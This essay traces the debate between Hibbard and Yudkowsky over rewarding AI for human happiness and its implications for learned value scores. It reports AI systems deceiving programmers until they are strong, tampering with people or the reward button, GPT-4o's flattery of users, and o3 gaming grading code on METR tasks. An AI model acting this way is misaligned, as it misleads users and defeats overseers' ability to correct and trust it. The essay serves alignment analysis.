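Hibbard replied on June 15 that people constantly depend on agreeing with one another about classifications. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as humans do if it is rewarded for agreeing with their classifications. He acknowledged that people disagree about some cases, but said they agree almost unanimously about what counts as a human, which excludes a molecular smiley face.

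Hibbard had already published a design along these lines in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), which replaced the fixed recognizer with two layers of learning. One layer learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognizes as human. The other learns how to act in the world, and is rewarded by human happiness as the first layer currently defines it. Hibbard reasoned that the world would keep changing, especially once it contained intelligent machines, so a recognizer that kept learning would be safer.

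Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He said the machine would make tiny molecular speakers that played "Yes! Good job!" instead of smiley faces. The design is also circular, because the recognizer determines who counts as human and those humans then correct the recognizer. If it ever classified a mannequin as human, the mannequin's agreement would count too. The design still improves on the 2001 version, because people could correct early mistakes, which they couldn't do with a fixed recognizer. It would fail only if the machine gained control over the agreement before people had corrected the mistakes that mattered.

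Yudkowsky's stronger reply came in *Magical Categories*. A consensus covers the cases people have already thought about, and technology creates new ones. He gave the example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece wouldn't teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece faced the question. People decide whether a concept applies to such a new case by consulting their other values. Even what counts as a smile depends on the purpose, since someone sorting artworks would say that the painted Mona Lisa is smiling.

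That's a good argument about hard cases, but the molecular smiley is an easy one. Hibbard was right that nearly everyone would classify it the same way, so a machine that could ask them would get a clear answer. The problem is strange futures that nobody thinks to ask about, or that people would misjudge if asked.

### Six conditions for a fair test

By June 7 Hibbard was tired of defending a design he had given up. He asked Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence or at friendliness. If it was friendliness, Hibbard wanted him to show it against a strong version, in which the superintelligence:

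1. recognizes humans and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning this as humans change;
2. counts people who have died as maximally unhappy, so that it has no reason to kill unhappy people;
3. combines everyone's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason to change the number of people;
4. gives unhappiness more weight than happiness;
5. models every human and what makes each of them happy in the long term;
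6. models how people affect one another's happiness.

Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. He commented only on the wording of the first condition, where he wanted "classify in the same way humans do" instead of "recognize as accurately as any human", and Hibbard accepted the change. The change matters because the condition now assumes exactly what Yudkowsky said designers didn't know how to achieve. That made the list worth taking seriously, since if the machine still does something terrible when its recognition is perfect, it has a problem that better recognition can't solve.

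Robin Lee Powell, another member of the SL4 list, did take it up, and said the machine would find the pleasure centers in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that he meant "long-term life satisfaction", not immediate pleasure. He argued that most people wouldn't call life with permanently stimulated pleasure centers a satisfying one, so the machine wouldn't count it as one either. Powell said the machine would then leave the "satisfaction centers" switched on instead. Hibbard asked why it would do something Powell could clearly see people wouldn't want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI cared only about what makes them happy. Hibbard thought that what people say, and their whole way of life, were part of how they express happiness.

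### Faces wired into permanent smiles

In 2008 Yudkowsky made the same kind of objection with a more gruesome example. Suppose Hibbard managed to give an AI a concept that covered exactly the facial expressions he would call smiles. The AI would work well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had nanotechnology, it would rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies.

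One commenter on the post thought this got the AI's early motives wrong. The programmers' smiles would bring the AI almost nothing compared with even a short period of mass-producing faces. An AI that understood this would behave well mainly to deceive its programmers, and might even tell them that it had grasped the morality behind their training.

The smiley-face example combines two different failures. A machine that fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces has learned the wrong concept. A machine that wires human faces into smiles may have the right concept of a smile, but it does terrible things because it maximizes the number of smiles. Hibbard's charge of contradiction applies at most to the first machine, because the second has not misidentified anything as a smile.

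A richer goal helps up to a point. A machine whose goal is for people to live satisfied lives would gain nothing by wiring their faces into smiles or keeping them still in permanent bliss. But it could still alter people so that they were truly satisfied with very little. They would then pass any test of satisfaction, and altering them might be far easier than building a world that satisfies people as they are now.

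### Hibbard's concession

Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of the Singularity Institute, argued with Hibbard about these questions from April to July 2012. Hibbard said that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed, but replied that being able to learn them doesn't give it a motive to act on them. Hibbard also argued that since every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, a goal derived from people's values would too. Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, that many would prefer human extinction without much suffering to the status quo, and that designers would still have to specify what counts as a human. Hibbard acknowledged that he had no proof of a solution, and his main worry was still political.

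In his note that September, Hibbard stated the 2008 version of the idea, that any mind much more intelligent than humans must value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. He wrote that the error is that the AI will maximize its reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He called this an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and credited Marcus Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* and Daniel Dewey's AGI-11 paper, but not Yudkowsky, with describing the problem. He still held that the claim about smiley faces was wrong, but added that his admission of the "true error" made it moot.

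So Hibbard conceded that a machine with the right concept of happiness would pursue it disastrously, but not that the machine would have the wrong concept. That distinction is fair, but the error he admitted is close to what Yudkowsky had been saying since the euphoride message of 2003, and closer still to Powell's objection about satisfaction centers, which Hibbard had rejected. Hibbard may simply have found the mathematical versions more convincing. In 2006 Yudkowsky had said he would have preferred to use AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, as his example, because it was the only proposal precise enough that its inventor couldn't dodge the criticism. He left it out because explaining it would have taken too much space.

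### Letting present people judge the future

The replacement has two stages. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard begins with a system that learns a model of the world, including every human's values, but doesn't act. Separate, safe AI systems with about human-level intelligence talk to people on its behalf, and it learns from records of those conversations.

The system chooses the program that best explains this record. A program's score is the probability it gives to the record, divided by 4 for each bit of the program's length. For example, a program that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2 gives the record 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that predicted the record with certainty would score higher than this one if it were one bit longer, since 1/4 is more than 0.128, but lower if it were two bits longer, since 1/16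 is less. Hibbard proved that the best program can be found in a finite time. He also proved that the system does nothing except report that program accurately, because the record is complete before the calculation starts and the system makes no predictions about what its report will cause.

A second system then acts in the world, using the model to score possible futures. Hibbard pointed out that asking the simulated people in each future to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 1 would recreate the old error, because the system could raise the scores by changing the people. So he has simulations of people as they are now explore each future through an interactive visualization and score it.

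Suppose an AI can bring about one of two futures. In the first, people are free and prosperous, and both they and we would score their lives 0.7. In the second, the AI has altered everyone to be delighted with a bare room, so they would score their lives 1.0 but we would score them 0.1. The obvious method uses their scores and picks the bare rooms, whereas Hibbard's uses ours and picks prosperity. Hibbard's system also fixes the list of scorers when it starts, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. Its formula gives more weight to improving low scores than high ones, much as the mother in Hibbard's 2001 example put her effort where it was needed.

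Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, called the old error "corrupting the reward generator" and kept the same solution. He also wrote there that Yudkowsky had been at the forefront of warning about machines that follow simple instructions literally. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, compared the design with one in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in which people might watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. He saw the similarity as a vindication. He also called the extra weight on low scores a hack and said the 2012 system could be computed in principle but not in practice.

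The new design removes the direct incentive to modify people, as long as the scores come from people as they are now. But values change and new people are born, so Hibbard thought the system should probably update the list and the values from time to time. He acknowledged that this carries risks, and that his earlier proofs about stable goals don't cover such updates.

Hibbard offered no proof that the second system avoids all unintended behavior, and he noted that the simulated people only see a future and don't live in it. This brings back a version of the smiley-face problem, because a powerful optimizer would look for whichever future made the best impression on the simulated people during a short visualization. That future could have something badly wrong that they don't see in that time, or be so strange that they no longer react as real people would.

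### Was it a straw man?

A reader of the blog Accelerating Future complained that Yudkowsky kept attacking a straw man, because nobody seriously thought a trivial goal would be enough. The reader wrote that "even Hibbard had complex goals in mind" but hadn't communicated this well. A commenter quoted the complaint under *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a LessWrong post about the 2011 paper.

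The complaint is correct about what Hibbard wanted. His idea of happiness included freedom, friends and meaningful work as early as 2003. But whether the machine would make smiley faces depends on what it is rewarded for, and in 2001 that was the output of a recognizer trained on expressions. The machine would learn the rest of Hibbard's idea only if the training included it. Yudkowsky called overlooking this the fallacy of magical categories, in which a simple word like "happiness" seems to include everything its author means by it.

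Yudkowsky's choice of target was less fair. In 2006 Hibbard told him that he repudiated the fixed recognizer and asked him to criticize the 2004 design instead. Yudkowsky declined because he saw the same problem in both and found no passage in the 2004 paper that would introduce the idea as clearly to an outside reader. He offered a footnote and a link to Hibbard's reply. Five years later, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* still cited the 2001 column and not the 2004 paper, although it also cited the email exchange, where readers could find Hibbard's objections. The 2004 design was no better at preventing a machine from changing people to make them happy, so Yudkowsky could have made his stronger argument against the design Hibbard defended.

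## Does it matter that AI now understands human values?

Hibbard and Muehlhauser agreed in 2012 that a machine able to threaten humanity could learn what people value. They were talking about a superintelligence. Language models, which learn to write from huge collections of human text, picked up a good deal about human values much earlier, while people can still retrain them or switch them off. Whether this weakens Yudkowsky's argument depends on which of three claims it supports:

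- Prediction: an AI can predict how people would judge an outcome.
- Scoring: designers can turn that ability into a score for outcomes that is good enough to serve as a goal.
- Wanting: an AI trained on the score comes to want what the score describes.

In the example of the mother in the burning building, an AI that can predict human reactions can tell that the explosion would horrify you. A good scoring function gives a low score to the explosion and to every other terrible plan that a powerful optimizer might find. An AI with the right goal rescues her even when nobody is checking.

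Yudkowsky's 2011 argument can hold even if all of these claims are true. He argued that a superintelligence with a short goal would produce a nearly worthless future, but a goal taken from a language model isn't short, since it depends on billions of learned numbers. Such a goal is arguably an example of the detailed learning from humans that he recommended in the paper. To conclude from the paper that careful designers would probably fail, you also have to doubt the claim about scoring or the claim about wanting.

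### The genie that knows

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought the scenario was incoherent. He argued that a machine that couldn't tell the difference between maximizing human pleasure and putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be just as confused about everything else, and so would be no threat to anyone. It might not know, for example, that a million amps would burn out its own circuits.

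Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in 2013 with an essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that a superintelligence would understand a person's wish, but that understanding it wouldn't give the AI a reason to grant it. Programmers write the goal for a "seed", an early system that later improves itself, when neither they nor the seed fully understand human values. They can't ask a superintelligence how to write the seed, because none exists yet. If they get the goal wrong, the AI will already be pursuing it by the time it can explain the mistake.

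Loosemore also accused his opponents of imagining an AI that treats its own conclusions as infallible. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to him, argues that the scenario doesn't require this. The AI can listen to people's protests and correctly conclude that its programmers now consider the goal a mistake, but still pursue it because the goal gives no weight to their opinion.

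This answers Loosemore, but Bensinger's version depends on timing, because it assumes that the seed AI knows too little about human values to help. But programmers today can consult a system with a fairly good grasp of human values before anyone has built a superintelligence.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should now expect the problem to be easier than they had thought. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

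1. MIRI considered two things hard: specifying a function that rates outcomes about as people would, and getting an AI to maximize it.
2. The main reason it gave for the difficulty of specifying the function was that human values are complex.
3. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and it gives its verdict when asked.
4. So the function is easier to obtain than MIRI suggested, even if getting an AI to maximize it is still hard.

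Barnett relied on MIRI's own texts for the first premise. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said the critical work was "mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and connecting the result properly to the part of the AI that chooses actions.

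Barnett stressed that he wasn't accusing MIRI of expecting AI to fail to understand people. An AI could understand human values and still lie about them or say nothing. But GPT-4 answers questions about right and wrong, so people can use its answers to score outcomes. He left open whether an AI would be motivated to pursue the outcomes that score well.

Some of the disagreement was about what "human values" means. GPT-4's answers to dilemmas are roughly what people would say if asked, but MIRI usually meant what people would endorse in reflective equilibrium. Barnett replied that the Outcome Pump story requires only the judgments people would actually make, and that Yudkowsky had since said he would count an AI that doesn't kill everyone as a success. That is a good reply if the aim is survival. But the 2011 paper was about whether the future would be worth much, and ordinary judgments could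 be a poor guide to futures very unlike the present.

### Yudkowsky's note and his earlier texts

In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky said it was obviously false that he had ever expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting human values. He explained in a later comment that the story was about how much information an AI's preferences must contain. He used 13,333 bits as a stand-in and said that any number between a hundred and a billion would pose about the same problem. The story doesn't imply that getting those bits into the AI is difficult, and is consistent with people simply entering 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

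The note is right about the story, because the Outcome Pump has no mind and so can't misunderstand anything. The note is also consistent with Yudkowsky's June 2006 statement to Hibbard that a superintelligence could easily tell a molecular smiley from a human smile.

It fits less well with what he wrote about weaker machines. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky said that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He meant transmitting the boundaries of categories such as "good", which he thought no training data from the AI's "childhood" could fully settle. He added that a solution would have to go beyond learning from human-labeled examples. The network in his tank story had the same problem, since it never learned what a tank was. In these texts he predicted trouble with scoring because the learner would acquire the wrong category. The success of language models is evidence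 against that prediction.

In the same post, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo later included a network that learned from human games and then from playing itself. Without any search, that network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Go isn't chess, and most of AlphaGo's strength came from combining networks with search, but neural networks learned much more from examples than Yudkowsky's joke implied.

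Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language this well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone else's remark that taking control of the Earth is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that were true, an AI would understand language too late for this to help anyone make it safe. The real change since 2011 seems to be that AI learned to handle language while it was still weak. Yudkowsky can consistently say that he always expected a superintelligence to understand us, but he didn't plan for weak systems that do.

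### A short pointer to a long goal

Barnett thought that a usable score would remove most of the difficulty complexity creates. Designers would only have to make an AI care about one function, instead of getting thousands of separate facts about human values into its preferences. A line of code can refer to a function however complicated the function is inside.

Yudkowsky answered that a function has to exist physically somewhere. If the score comes from a person pressing a button, an AI that experiments will discover that it can raise its score by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control. He argued that judging a plan is usually easier than coming up with one, and that people could check plans with the help of tools that have no goals of their own.

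One skeptic pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves anything. The comparison is a little unfair to Barnett because, unlike a stranger who knows nothing about the decision, a language model can read the AI's whole plan, comment on each step, and answer a million questions a day.

A more technical objection is that a better model of the world makes bad goals easier to specify too. Suppose training favors simple goals, so that each extra bit in a goal's description halves its chance of emerging. If it takes 50 bits to specify human values and 30 bits to specify "get high ratings", the ratings goal is 2^20, or about a million, times more likely to emerge. If a better model of the world saves 20 bits on each, the descriptions shrink to 30 and 10 bits, but the ratio stays the same. These numbers are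 made up, and nobody knows the real ones. Human values might have the shorter description. But knowing that their description is short isn't enough, because the odds also depend on how long the descriptions of rival goals are.

The exchange also makes complexity seem less central than it did in the 2011 paper. If nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal, then even a goal as simple as making diamonds is a problem. Yudkowsky answers that complexity makes an already unreliable process harder and more dangerous. Perhaps it does, but developers already train machines to compute extremely complicated functions. The harder step would be getting such a function to serve as the machine's values, and the function's complexity may not make that step much harder.

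### Hibbard's recognizer reconsidered

Jacob Cannell, a longtime LessWrong commenter, used a similar distinction to defend Hibbard. Bensinger's genie learns human values while modeling the world but has no reason to act on them. Hibbard wanted to train a recognizer before the AI reached human intelligence and make the recognizer's output the AI's goal. The objection that a superintelligence would know human values but not care about them therefore does not apply to his proposal. Cannell thought Yudkowsky's actual objection was that the recognizer would learn something superficial about faces. He also thought deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had made that less likely. Cannell still didn't expect the 2001 design to work as written.

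His main opponent in the thread replied that the people who label the examples make mistakes. A good learner would learn to predict those mistakes too, and so would end up with the concept "looks happy to humans". An AI that maximized this would get very good at fooling people.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, disputed a different step. He argued that realistic agents don't simply try to maximize their reward. Rewards reinforce whatever thinking preceded them, so what an agent learns depends on what it was already thinking and when the rewards came. For example, GPT models learn to predict text, but according to Pope, a model told that it can influence its future training texts doesn't just choose the ones that are easiest to predict.

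Pope doubted that Hibbard's proposal would work, and claimed only that the smiley-face objection doesn't clearly refute it. That seems right, but the same reasoning also counts against Hibbard, since rewarding a machine for human happiness doesn't guarantee that it will love people any more than it guarantees that it will crave smiles.

### How far can anyone trust the score?

On familiar moral questions, language models match people closely. *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios and average human ratings. In a 2025 study by Dillion and other colleagues, Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. These results are strong evidence that models can predict people's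 moral judgments, but weaker evidence about using models for scoring, because nobody in these studies was searching for cases that would make the model go wrong.

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis (2024) explained that such a search matters because, when it is huge, it can find the rare cases that a score gets wrong. He agreed that learned systems rarely leave out one essential thing, as Yudkowsky's hypothetical mind without boredom does. Image generators, for example, don't leave the nostrils off faces.

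Davis described an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to separate points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million test points. But its boundary was still wrong along most axes, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres that random testing hadn't found.

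Adversarial training is a partial remedy. At each step, an attacker looks for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to classify the altered image correctly. Gaziv and colleagues trained image classifiers this way and attacked them with changes of up to size 30, on a scale where two typical photographs differ by about 130. Changes that fooled the classifiers also changed what people reported seeing when they looked for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size did not. Davis took this as a clue that training can remove a network's strange errors, since these networks had come to respond to images much as humans do.

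A reader replied that adversarial training requires both correct labels for the altered cases and a limit on what the attacker may do. Nobody knows what limit to set for a superintelligence that can rearrange the world. The experiment also showed that small, well-chosen changes can mislead people, so their labels are less trustworthy in the very cases the optimizer searches.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing a learned score too hard. They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained other models to imitate its ratings, and then optimized a language model's answers against the imitations. The stand-in's rating of the answers rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and picked the one that an imitation rated highest, the improvement in the stand-in's rating roughly followed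 the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far optimization has moved the answers from their starting point. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the improvement peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. Larger imitations trained on more data held up better, but optimizing against them too far still lowered the stand-in's rating.

OpenAI gave a real example in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its standard tests had looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt something was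 slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

A thumbs-up is a sign that someone is pleased, much like the smiles in Hibbard's 2001 design. GPT-4o could surely have explained what flattery is and why it's bad for people, but it flattered users anyway because its training rewarded approval. This is a small-scale case of what Cannell's opponent predicted. It also shows why Hibbard wanted people to be able to correct the recognizer, because OpenAI noticed the mistake and could still undo it.

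### Does the AI want what it says it wants?

The research organization METR found a more direct gap between recognizing what users want and doing it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming and research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, o3 instead found the answer that the grading software had already computed and returned it. After o3 had cheated on a task, METR asked it ten times whether its behavior matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. It cheated in about 30 percent of runs on one set of tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked, but in fewer than 1 percent on another set.

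In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 only predicts human morality without caring about it. He thought the simpler explanation was that good behavior generalizes from training in the natural way, as you might expect in a person. He added that this doesn't show that AIs smarter than humans will be easy to align. METR's results suggest that how well good behavior generalizes depends a lot on what training rewarded.

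Barnett also asked which observations would count against Yudkowsky's theory, and proposed two. One was a model that matches a top human at months-long computer work, carries out instructions as intended, and lets people modify it or shut it down. The other was a world where AI research has produced nanotechnology good enough to copy a strawberry cell by cell, shops sell the strawberries, and everyone is still alive. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about the book Yudkowsky and Soares published that year. Barnett's question is fair, because if AI will behave well only until it is strong enough to resist correction, it should behave well today, which his more hopeful view also predicts.
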